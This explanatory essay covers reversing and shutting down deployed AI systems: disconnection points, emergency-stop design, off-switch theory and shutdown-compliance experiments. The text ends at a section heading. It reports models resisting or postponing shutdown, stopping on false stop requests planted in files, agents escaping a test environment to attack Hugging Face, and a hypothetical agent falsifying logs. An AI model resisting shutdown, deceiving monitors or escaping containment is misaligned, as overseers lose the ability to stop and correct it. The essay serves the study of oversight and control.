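# Reversibility and Easy Disconnection in Deployed AI Systems

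## What it means to switch off or undo a deployed AI system

Reversibility, for a technology in use, is the ability both to stop its use and to undo its unwanted effects. Companies, public bodies and private people use AI systems for daily work, and any of these uses may have to end because the system does harm, a government forbids it, its maker retires it, or the user no longer wants it. Refineries and chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems, and in 2026 American lawmakers proposed requiring something similar for AI under the popular name "kill switch". Some of the proposals would let officials order its use, as Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

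Many deployed AI systems are conversational assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people use mainly by exchanging messages. An agent also takes actions through tools such as files, browsers and email accounts. The same product often acts as an assistant when it answers questions and as an agent when it sorts the user's inbox. Both run on a model, which consists of its weights, a file of learned numbers. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computing power can run the model. Disconnection means ending the use of such a system at some point between the user and the power supply.

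A common first reaction to talk of dangerous AI is to ask why people could not just unplug it. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that officials at the British Foreign Office asked its writer this question. The post lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug: it gains power quickly, people fail to perceive the danger, it has no single point of failure, other valuable things depend on it, it can defend itself, and it spreads or copies itself. The first two delay people's response. Redundancy and copying mean that people have to shut the system down in more places, while dependence means that a shutdown they could easily carry out would damage other things they value. The post also asks who the "we" in the question is, but mostly leaves this open.

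Powerful AI systems run across many computers and have no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) pointed out when it reported President Trump's idea of "a little gear" that stops an unwelcome robot. But there are many ways to switch off part of such a system, and different people control them.

### From the app to the power supply

When someone types a question into an assistant's phone app, the app sends the text over the internet to the provider's service. The service is a set of programs that check the user's account, add the earlier part of the conversation and pass everything to computers that hold the model weights in their chips' memory. The chips compute a reply piece by piece, and the service sends it back. The chips are in a data centre, which may belong to the developer or to a cloud company that rents out computers.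 The data centre runs on grid electricity, usually with backup power. A busy service runs many copies of the same weights at once, often in several places.

| Point of disconnection | Who can act there | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| App or device | The user | The account, tasks already handed over, everyone else's use |
| Account | The user, the provider, the employer for a work account | The same model for all other customers |
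| Connected apps and tools | The user, the employer, the company behind the connected app | The assistant itself, with whatever data it has already copied into chats |
| Provider's service | The developer or other company that operates it | The stored weights, and other services that run the same model |
| A copy of the weights | Whoever holds that copy | Every other copy |
| Chips and data centre | The owner or cloud operator | Copies in other data centres |
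| Power supply | The data-centre operator or the electricity company | Backup power for a while, and copies elsewhere |

A user can easily disconnect from an AI model, but doing so may not stop work already under way. According to *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, nobody can shut down these models by turning off a phone. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a user can start a session on remote computers, and Anthropic says the session keeps running after the user closes the laptop. ChatGPT can also run tasks on a schedule or in response to an incoming email. Some of these tasks run in the cloud, while others need files on the user's own machine, and for those OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* tells the user to keep the computer on. Closing the laptop therefore stops some tasks but not others. To stop a cloud task, the user has to find it in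 a list and pause or delete it. Even then, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a colleague who made a copy through a shared link still has that copy.

Employers can also switch off parts of a system. Administrators of company accounts can decide which outside apps ChatGPT may use and, on some plans, whether staff may create tasks that respond to events. Axios reports that the software company Salesforce sells a product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. Switching off can also mean slowing or pausing a system as well as shutting it down. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress would require certain powerful systems to support all three, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (2026).

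Controls further along the chain are more powerful, but they also affect more people who are not involved in the problem. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control at a given level the "intervention owner", who may not be the developer. Most levels offer both a narrow and a broad option. An operator can, for example, disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the links between chips among the possible controls at this level. The choice of control depends on the problem. If a customer uses a commercial model to commit crimes, the provider can restrict their access or block their network address. If an agent leaves its test environment without its operator noticing, someone must first work out where it is running and whom to contact, and several intervention owners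 may need to act together.

Governments are mostly outside this chain and act on it through orders to the companies inside. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a state's kill switch as the use of sanctions or export controls to cut off the access or updates that a system needs to keep running. The United States used this power on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a Small Wars Journal digest of an analysis by Alan Rozenshtein, Anthropic could not verify nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide.

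### Two conditions for reversibility

The discussion so far concerns stopping a technology, but reversibility also requires undoing its effects, and the most careful account of that comes from nuclear energy. Jan Peter Bergen's *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (2017) treats a new technology as an experiment on society, because laboratories cannot reveal all its risks. People keep learning about it after its introduction, and they may learn that they should not continue. Bergen therefore considers a technology reversible only if society can stop its further development and deployment and can also undo their undesirable outcomes.

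A technology can do well on one condition and badly on the other. In the United States, the expansion of nuclear power had stopped by the end of the 1970s, as costs rose and regulators grew stricter, but the spent fuel remained. Partitioning and transmutation, a process still under development, is the opposite case. It would separate the long-lived components of nuclear waste and convert them into shorter-lived ones. This might cut the waste's hazardous life to between 500 and 1,000 years, making the effects of nuclear power easier to undo. But the process needs such costly and complex plants that a country might find it very hard to give up once it had built them. Bergen calls this kind of conflict the reversibility paradox.

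His main test case, the geological disposal of nuclear waste, does poorly on both counts. It means burying the most dangerous waste deep underground, behind glass, canisters, clay and rock, for many thousands of years. In *Reversible Experiments* (2016), Bergen applies the first condition by asking whether an authorised body could reasonably switch to something else if problems arose. He thinks this would be difficult at best in the United States. An expert committee recommended burial in 1957, "without concern for its recovery". Federal agencies then built research, regulation and policy around the idea, Congress wrote it into law in 1982, and alternatives such as disposal under the seabed never received comparable development. The Obama administration gave up the planned site at Yucca Mountain in 2011, but burial remained the preferred solution even though the country had no working repository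 for civilian waste. On this account, a technology can be hard to stop even when it barely exists. Bergen concedes that the lack of an equally good alternative weakens this argument, since nobody can prove that the country would have refused one.

For the second condition, he ranks four ways of undoing harm by how close they come to the impossible ideal of going back and starting over.

- Remediation removes the source of the problem and lets the surrounding system recover largely by its own workings.
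- Reconstruction removes the source and actively rebuilds the earlier state.
- Containment leaves the source in place and shields people from it.
- Compensation makes amends to victims where even shielding fails.

Geological disposal contains the waste, but it also makes a later change of strategy harder, since the tunnels may be full and closed by the time anyone can treat the waste on a large scale. Supporters can reply that containment is the responsible choice for now because no available technology eliminates the waste. Bergen accepts much of this argument, but he seems right to object that this form of containment shuts out better options that might come later.

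Yet the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011) calls the same technology "in principle always a reversible technology". The Agency, which serves governments with nuclear programmes, distinguishes reversibility, the ability in principle to reverse decisions made while a repository is being planned and built, from retrievability, the ability in principle to get the waste out again. It asks only that retrieval be feasible, and someone could always dig the waste up with enough resolve, money and engineering. Bergen wants a switch that a real authority could make in a reasonable time and that removes the source of the danger. Much of the disagreement is about how much effort a reversal can take before the technology no longer counts as reversible. CoRWM, Britain's advisory committee on radioactive waste, has also used "reversibility" for recovering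 the waste by running the original emplacement process backwards, which is close to what the Agency calls retrievability.

The Agency's distinction applies quite directly to AI. A hospital that lets an assistant draft its discharge letters can reverse that decision at the next board meeting. But by then patients and their doctors have the letters, and retrieving them means tracing each one, finding the errors and asking what anyone did because of them.

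### Four acts and four examples

Bergen's concrete version of the first condition concerns switching to an alternative, which makes sense because a country that abandons burial still has the waste. Stopping is thus only one of four acts that "switch it off" can cover. Stopping halts a system in operation. Undoing removes or offsets what it has already done. Replacing puts another system in its place. A rollback, the return to an earlier version, is one form of replacing. Doing without means carrying on with no such system, by hand or with a simpler fallback.

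A user who closes a chat window stops the conversation but does not undo it. In most cases she can open another assistant or manage without one, but the saved chat remains until she deletes it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that a deleted chat disappears from her view immediately and that OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats already separated from her identity. Files that she saved separately may remain. Neither she nor OpenAI's support staff can restore a deleted chat. If she disconnects her email account, ChatGPT loses future access to the mail, but OpenAI warns that conversations that already drew on it remain.

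A developer can withdraw a model version from every user of a service at once, without access to their devices. As long as the developer keeps the weights, it can restore the version, so withdrawal is unusually easy to reverse. Withdrawal does not remove the code and letters the model has already written. Users, as well as the developer, have to deal with replacing the model. NEPIC, a British industry group, complained that the American order of June 2026 cut the United Kingdom off from the two models without warning. Anyone there who had built a process around them had to find a substitute or do without.

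Suppose an agent emails the wrong client. The stop button prevents the next message but leaves this one in the client's inbox. The user can send an apology and a correction, which is a compensating action, meaning a new action that offsets an earlier one that can't be undone. It is easier to catch the mistake before the message is sent. In ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, an action that sends a message may require approval, and the task then pauses until the user has reviewed it. Without an approval step, mistakes can accumulate before anyone notices. OpenAI allows a user's event-triggered tasks up to 30 runs an hour in total, so someone who notices a fault after two hours could have 60 runs to check. Stopping an agent also doesn't clear the data it leaves behind. OpenAI advises users to stop a suspicious task immediately, and separately to clear the data in the agent's remote browser after a sensitive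 session.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, no one can switch off every copy. Anyone can download and run the published weights, and each user can switch off only their own copy. The developer can take down the download page, close its own service and release a better model, but people who already have the weights can keep running them.

### By whom, at what cost and until when

These cases fit Bergen's conclusion that reversibility is a matter of degree. He also concludes that it depends on what people are able to do, so the same equipment may be more reversible in one country or institution than in another. A claim that an AI system "can be switched off" is therefore incomplete without specifying who can do it. The woman with the phone can leave her assistant in a second but can never shut it down. Its developer can shut down the service, but cannot recall her letters.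 Bergen leaves open who ought to meet his two conditions, and he doubts that a central authority is the right answer for technologies without central control, such as genetically modified seeds. An assistant that runs only on its developer's service is centrally controlled, whereas published weights are more like the seeds.

A definition also needs to account for the effort and lost revenue that reversal can involve. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency accepts that reversal takes effort but expects that effort to be reasonable. For AI, much of it falls on people other than the person who switches the system off. *If Anyone Builds It* doubts that companies will readily turn off systems that earn them revenue, even if they have good access to the controls.

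Reversing a decision can also get harder with time. Buried waste becomes harder and more expensive to recover as a repository fills and closes, and the Agency wants planners to tell the public so. Decisions about AI systems also reach a point after which they can't be fully undone, though on very different timescales. Sending an email is fully reversible until the agent sends it, publishing weights is reversible until the first stranger downloads them, and withdrawing a model is reversible for as long as somebody keeps the file.

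Reversibility should not be maximised. Bergen observes that a technology needs some stability to work, and that people's continued reliance on it is part of what makes it hard to reverse. He proposes that technologies be "as reversible as reasonably achievable", modelled on a rule in radiation protection, but he offers no formula for what is reasonable, because the costs and benefits of an experiment with a new technology are partly unknown. The Agency reports a firmer rule among the national waste programmes. Regulators must be satisfied that a closed repository is safe without relying on retrieval, and the ability to retrieve the waste does not justify going ahead before then. A developer that releases an assistant because it can withdraw it later would fail such a test, since withdrawal does nothing about the harm the assistant has already caused.

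## How to build a stop that works

Emergency stops are long established in factories, and two international standards set out what they have to do. Under ISO 13850, a single human action starts the emergency stop, which "shall override all other functions". A worker whose sleeve is caught in a press does not have to log in, choose from a menu or wait for the press to finish its cycle. IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, covers how the machine comes to rest. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, while a category 1 stop slows the machine under control and then cuts power. Neither is safer in general. A heavy drum that would keep spinning after a power cut may stop sooner if its motor brakes it first.

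An emergency button of this kind works best when someone stands near the machine and can see what is wrong. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examines what changes when the danger is harder to see and the machine is harder to halt. He distinguishes four types of stop, using the escalator, the process plant, the railway and agentic AI as examples.

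### From the escalator to the agent

An escalator is an easy case for a stop button because people can see the danger, anyone may press the button, and stopping the steps is generally safe. Yet in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston, his shirt tightened around his throat, and for more than twenty minutes riders passed without pressing the marked button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Two incidents are little evidence of whether such campaigns work, but they suggest that a stop depends on people knowing to use the button as well as on having one. Pressing the button needlessly can also hurt people, since a sudden halt can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit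 authority at first did not advertise its escalator buttons because it feared pranksters, and it put up prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider.

Stopping a chemical plant is dangerous because the running plant keeps hot, pressurised and reactive substances under control, and a sudden halt can release them all at once. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order to reach a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system, and whatever relied on it, causes no further harm. Sensors, control logic and shutdown valves do part of this automatically. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state, so a broken wire causes a shutdown instead of preventing one. But the automatic layer runs on software, which attackers can target. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware,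 later named Triton, built to reprogram the safety controllers. It was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

On a railway, the difficulty is coordination, because nobody has both all the information and all the controls. A passenger who pulls the alarm may see the danger better than anyone else, but the alarm has to reach the driver, the driver has to follow the signals, and the controllers have to account for the trains behind.

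According to Perez, agentic AI combines these difficulties, so a stop may have to be safe, sequenced, authenticated and coordinated at once. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new server and deletes each batch after copying it. An immediate stop could leave half the records in each place, and the staff would not know which copies are complete. A controlled stop would finish the current batch first, but would let a faulty agent run a little longer. Tasks the agent has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent to other programs also need closing one by one. Agentic AI also brings a difficulty that no earlier machine had, because a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it.

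Perez also sets out six scenarios in which a stop fails, but resistance by the system plays a part in only one. The others are more ordinary, and four of them point to quite different remedies:

- A trading agent sells a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. No button is quick enough here, so the owner needs limits on the size or pace of trades that apply from the start.
- A connected oven overheats while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. A physical switch on the oven would help, as it does on the escalator.
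- An assistant drifts beyond its task by small steps, none of which justifies a stop. Someone has to watch the pattern. Perez cites tests by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average almost four steps before they occurred.
- A pilot continues an unstable landing approach although the rules require a go-around. Only about 3% of such approaches end in one, and aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

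### Who can stop an AI system, and what else stops with it

Someone who revokes an agent's access key knows that the key no longer works, but not whether the agent has stopped. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore include how to verify a shutdown among the questions that anyone ordering one has to answer, along with which action would halt the incident with the least disruption.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, puts the possible responses to an out-of-control system in order and explains how each can go wrong. Detection comes first, and it fails if the system conceals its activity or nobody is watching closely. Five ways of stopping the system follow, each generally blunter than the last. The side effects in the third column depend on who shares the equipment.

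| Action | Who can take it | What else may stop | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials or disconnect from the network voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | Other programs that use the same accounts or connection | The agent holds keys or accounts that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Every other customer's use of the model | Copies already run on computers that the developer does not control |
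| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | Other tenants' work in the building | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Compel network companies to disconnect it | Carriers, internet exchanges, data-centre landlords | Other traffic on the same links | One missed path keeps the system connected |
| Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator, government | Everything on the site without backup power | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

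Several of these actions are technically easy. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* article, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation as saying of local stops, "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents seen so far, but he calls doing the same on a global scale almost impossible. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in knowing which cable to unplug and reaching someone who can unplug it before the system has moved.

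Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which several safeguards fail together. A medium-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented space in a shared data centre. The licence gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent, so the developer can't shut it down. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates more credentials for itself under the firm's billing account. It also feeds the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing. Colgan and colleagues reasonably argue that a safety engineer who treated these failures as independent accidents would multiply small probabilities and conclude that they were very unlikely to happen together, whereas a capable system working against its operators would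 try to cause them all at once.

Chemical plants treat a lost signal as an alarm, and one proposal applies the same principle to data-centre chips. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip could depend on a keep-alive signal and stop if no message from the authorities arrived within a minute. Nobody would have to find the right cable, and an agent that cut the link to its overseers would switch itself off. But a fault in the signal would also halt computing for hospitals and banks, and anyone who could forge or withhold the signal would control every chip that depended on it. A chip also has no equivalent of the plant's sequence of valves, so software around it would still have to bring interrupted work to a safe state.

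### Why cutting the electricity is a weak backstop

Cutting the power is last on the ladder because it is the least precise and most expensive way to stop a system, though it is the one most people think of first. Colgan and colleagues find that if the United States decided tomorrow that it had to stop an escaped system this way, no federal or state official could do so quickly within the law.

Authorities trying to stop a runaway agent by cutting grid power would first have to find the building it runs in. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could host the agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the giant facilities that train models. Cutting the grid connection would then have to shut the building down, but data centres keep backup power to prevent that. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they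 lost the grid.

The third obstacle is the law, and according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) it is the main one. Power grid rules do not provide for quickly disconnecting an industrial customer because of what it is doing to people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved refuse to act, the realistic option is a court order, and the agent may have copied itself elsewhere before a judge signs it.

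A sudden cut can also be a hazard for the power grid, because a large data centre can shed gigawatts in a fraction of a second. IFP, an American think tank, contrasts data centres with aluminium smelters, which have to change their power use slowly and so give grid operators time to react. Here too, a controlled stop that reduces the load in steps would be safer for everything connected to the machine, but slower.

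The power switch can still be useful because a willing operator can turn off its own machines and generators. Colgan and colleagues' finding concerns the government's ability to compel a fast shutdown through the grid. They consider a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware and set aside the most extreme emergency, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. They concede that a government shutdown order would not help against an agent that can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it.

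### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

A stop that acts earlier disrupts less, so much of the engineering effort goes into the software that runs the agent. Engineers and regulators want this software to provide interruptibility, which means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. ISO 13850 did not need to rule out tampering by the machine itself, because a press does not rewire its own stop button.

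To build a stop that works, developers have to place it outside the agent's reasoning loop, the cycle in which the model reads the latest result and chooses the next action. This means using a command that ends the program whatever the model has just written, rather than a sentence in the agent's instructions telling it to halt on request. Singapore's technology regulator similarly advises running the kill switch for OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, on a separate control layer that the agent cannot touch. Huawei's rules for agents on its HarmonyOS operating system forbid them to disable the back key or the function that ends a process. Disabling either would trap the user in the agent's session.

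Interruptibility also includes measures short of a full stop. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework proposes a "containment ladder" that starts with slowing the agent's tool use, moves to isolating sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch that allows no recovery. In Claude Code, a user can redirect the agent mid-task without ending the task. Such partial measures matter because people hesitate to use a stop that destroys an afternoon's work. The organisation that uses the agent has to decide in advance which anomaly justifies which response. Whoever controls the environment the agent ran in has to reverse its actions, since they have access to the changed files and accounts.

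These arrangements guard against the possibility that an agent might interfere with its own shutdown. Since before agents were sold commercially, researchers have studied whether an agent would do this and whether designers could remove the motive instead of protecting the off switch.

### Would a rational machine let people switch it off?

A machine that maximises its chance of completing a task has a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because shutdown means failure. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell wrote with three colleagues at Berkeley, looks for conditions under which this reason disappears. It models a robot whose goal is whatever is good for a human, but which is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the human,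 switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and the human knows which is the case. The robot's three choices then have these expected values:

- acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for the human's decision: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

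Waiting is best because the human blocks the action in exactly those cases where it would do harm. The robot gains 6 over its next best option by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, with the human's choice about the switch as the information.

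But people make mistakes, so suppose the human decides wrongly with probability *e* in either case. The robot then gets the good outcome less often and sometimes goes ahead with the bad one, so waiting is worth 7(1 − *e*) − 6*e*, or 7 − 13*e*. This is still better than acting at once as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%, so in this example the robot should wait even if the human is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

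The margin shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of the good outcome at 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so a human who errs more than about 2% of the time is no longer worth consulting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car can be quite sure what its passenger needs, and the passenger is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. A robot with no uncertainty defers only to a perfectly rational human.

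The paper assumes that the human errs mostly when little is at stake, which is a gentler model than a fixed error rate. If such a person wrongly blocked the +10 action 27% of the time, the paper's formula would have them wrongly allow the −20 action only about 12% of the time. Waiting would then be worth 4.4, compared with 3.5 under a fixed error rate of 27%. Which model fits better depends on the overseer. The fixed rate may be closer for someone who has approved two hundred harmless requests that morning and no longer reads them.

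The result depends on three assumptions: the robot aims at the human's good, it is uncertain what that good is, and the human's decision depends on whether the action is actually good or bad. Without the third, pressing the switch would end the robot's work without giving it any information, so waiting would never be better than both alternatives. The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. The game shows how a machine with that goal would behave but not how to train one, and developers don't write a utility function for today's language models to maximise.

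The philosopher Elliott Thornley reaches a more pessimistic result, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains before disputing what follows from it. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In his model, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. He assumes that the agent's preferences are orderly in several familiar ways (for instance, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and that it cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has interfered with the button. He proves that such an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers its prospects with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers its prospects after one. Only an agent with no preference either way lacks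 a motive to interfere, and an agent that pursues goals competently will usually have a preference.

This can be consistent with the off-switch game. The robot in the game defers because it takes a press of the switch to mean that continuing would be harmful, so after a press it no longer prefers to continue. If it becomes certain of its goal or stops trusting the human's judgment, Thornley's problem returns.

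David Thorstad objects mainly to the assumption about interference. When he asks his dog to drop something it would rather eat, the dog drops it, because its preferences depend on whether he has asked. An agent could similarly prefer to keep working unless someone with authority tells it to stop. He also argues that the theorem establishes too little about catastrophe, since an agent whose goals include human welfare would have strong reasons not to resist a shutdown that prevents a disaster. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who treats the theorem as proof that AI will be uncontrollable. But someone still has to train the agent to put obeying a stop request ahead of its task under every kind of pressure.

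*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines how far a stop command has to outrank the agent's task. If a designer gives the agent a penalty of a million points for blocking a shutdown, a task worth two million would still make blocking worthwhile. No finite penalty rules this out for every possible task, so the stop command needs a priority that no amount of task reward can outweigh. Perez points out that even this solution requires surroundings that can handle the transition to a safe state, which is the same problem as at the chemical plant.

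In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what it can reach, with the off switch between them. The inner sandbox would be deliberately weak, so that an AI with any ability its makers consider dangerous could escape it and reach the switch. For example, the makers could set up a web page that shuts the AI down on a single visit, and tell the AI about it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web would use it to shut itself down, while one too weak to reach the switch would pursue its secondary goal of being useful.

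Conitzer lists many of the difficulties himself. The AI might shut itself down destructively, or first create other AIs to make sure that it stays off. Users might come to depend on a system that later shuts itself down. The people who run the system may be the weakest point. After an unexpected shutdown, they would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the system back on, and if they kept doing so, the valve would provide no protection. Developers can add the valve to other safeguards, which is an advantage. But it still needs an AI that reliably pursues the goals it has been given, and if developers could count on that, they would need the valve less.

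### What models do when told to stop

In experiments, some leading models interfered with a shutdown in most runs when researchers put them under pressure, for example by announcing that the shutdown would cut short an assigned task. Telling the models to allow the shutdown helped in some cases but not in others. Schlatter and colleagues, whose work Perez reviews, found that most models became more likely to resist when this instruction moved from the user's message to the system prompt, even though the system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions and ranks above the user's message.

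This evidence has considerable limits. The dilemmas are staged, models often treat them as possible tests, and nobody knows how often resistance occurs in real use. Thorstad notes that in Schlatter's experiment, the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came largely from one model out of thirteen. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown proceed, the resistance disappeared. Some apparent resistance may therefore be confusion about conflicting orders. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark of realistic, entirely benign scenarios, the rate of resistance to shutdown was roughly 16%, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehaviour they measured and far below the rates in the high-pressure dilemmas.

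The newest large test found even lower rates of noncompliance in ordinary programming work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), inserted a request to stop at various points in recordings of agents at work and tested how seven recent models responded. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The rates differed widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, failed to comply 11.7% of the time on the second set, while Fable 5 complied every time.

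The agents in these trials could check a digital signature to verify that a request came from their operator. Without this check, compliance mostly got worse. On the second set of tasks, Fable 5 went from complete compliance to ignoring 23% of requests, and Qwen ignored almost half. The researchers then hid false stop requests in files and query results that the agents read. The right response was to carry on, which Qwen always did, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 false requests. Training a model to obey any message that looks like a stop order makes it easy to sabotage, but training it to be suspicious makes it hard to stop. Perez describes a case outside such trials in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

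A signature check reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the responses that failed to comply came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. One model, Kimi K3, verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked for a delay because it hadn't yet submitted its finished work. Some failures weren't defiance. In almost a fifth of the failures in those sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. When the stated reason for the request was a nearly exhausted budget, some agents took it as a cue to hurry. In the runs without a signature check, about three-quarters of the agents that failed to comply carried on with the task without refusing outright, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed most of the failures.

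Even a failure rate of 1% is too high for an emergency stop if thousands of agents are running. This is a reason to take the decision away from the model, which is possible because a model only produces text. When it "sends an email", it writes a request, and a separate program that holds the account carries it out. As Perez stresses, that program is conventional software, and an operator can halt it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes next. The program can also verify who sent a stop order, as a bank's computer would, so the agent doesn't have to guess whether the order is genuine. A controlled stop should work the same way. If the surrounding software finishes the current batch of records and then withdraws access, the model gets no extra turns in which to argue against the stop or rush its work.

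Such a stop works reliably only if the agent can't get past the boundary around it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities found a way to communicate and broke out onto the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

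Operators need to give an agent only the permissions its task requires and keep a full list of them, because they cannot revoke access they don't know about. They also have to protect the stopping software itself, as the Triton attack showed. Where an agent controls an oven, a vehicle or a door, the device still needs a stop button that anyone can use, because the person most likely to be standing beside it may not be the account holder.

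## What can be undone after an AI system has acted

Even a well-executed stop does not undo an agent's earlier actions. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) argues that a more capable model would not solve this, since no amount of planning can recall a delivered email. The paper sorts actions by what people can do afterwards. A reversible action can be undone exactly. A compensable action cannot, but a further action can bring about an acceptable result. An irreversible action has no remedy, or only one at a prohibitive cost. The examples below are invented.

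| Effect | From a chat reply | From an agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly restorable | An assistant rewrites a paragraph badly, and the writer pastes the old one back | An agent renames 200 photos, and the owner restores the names from a saved list |
| Only compensable | An assistant names the wrong spare part, and the buyer pays the postage to exchange it | An agent books the wrong train, and the traveller cancels for a fee |
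| Permanent | An assistant wrongly calls a wild mushroom edible, and the user eats it | An agent emails a patient's diagnosis to her employer |

A chat reply has no effect until someone reads it, so its class depends on the reader. The answer about the mushroom does no harm to someone who asked out of curiosity. Nobody can return a reader to the state they were in before reading a reply, whereas software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, so that the agent carries on as if the later steps had not happened.

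*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever wants to restore it must be able to do so without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. Suppose an agent marks a £900 sofa down to £90 in an online shop. The owner knows the old price and can restore it in a minute, but if three customers have already ordered, the shop has to honour the orders or apologise and cancel them.

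Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the message. Both seem right about some emails. A correction almost completely repairs a wrong meeting time but does nothing for a leaked client list. Software that cannot tell these cases apart should probably treat the email as irreversible.

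Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. About 62% of the tools only read or search, so they change nothing. Of the 203 that do change something, they labelled 115 "irreversible" and only 31 "restorable". These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI help, he kept the draft label in 75 cases and chose a class that is harder to reverse in 67.

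AI agents seem to take irreversible actions rarely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude classified the calls without seeing what the customers' own systems did next. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their work.

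### The April 2025 rollback of GPT-4o

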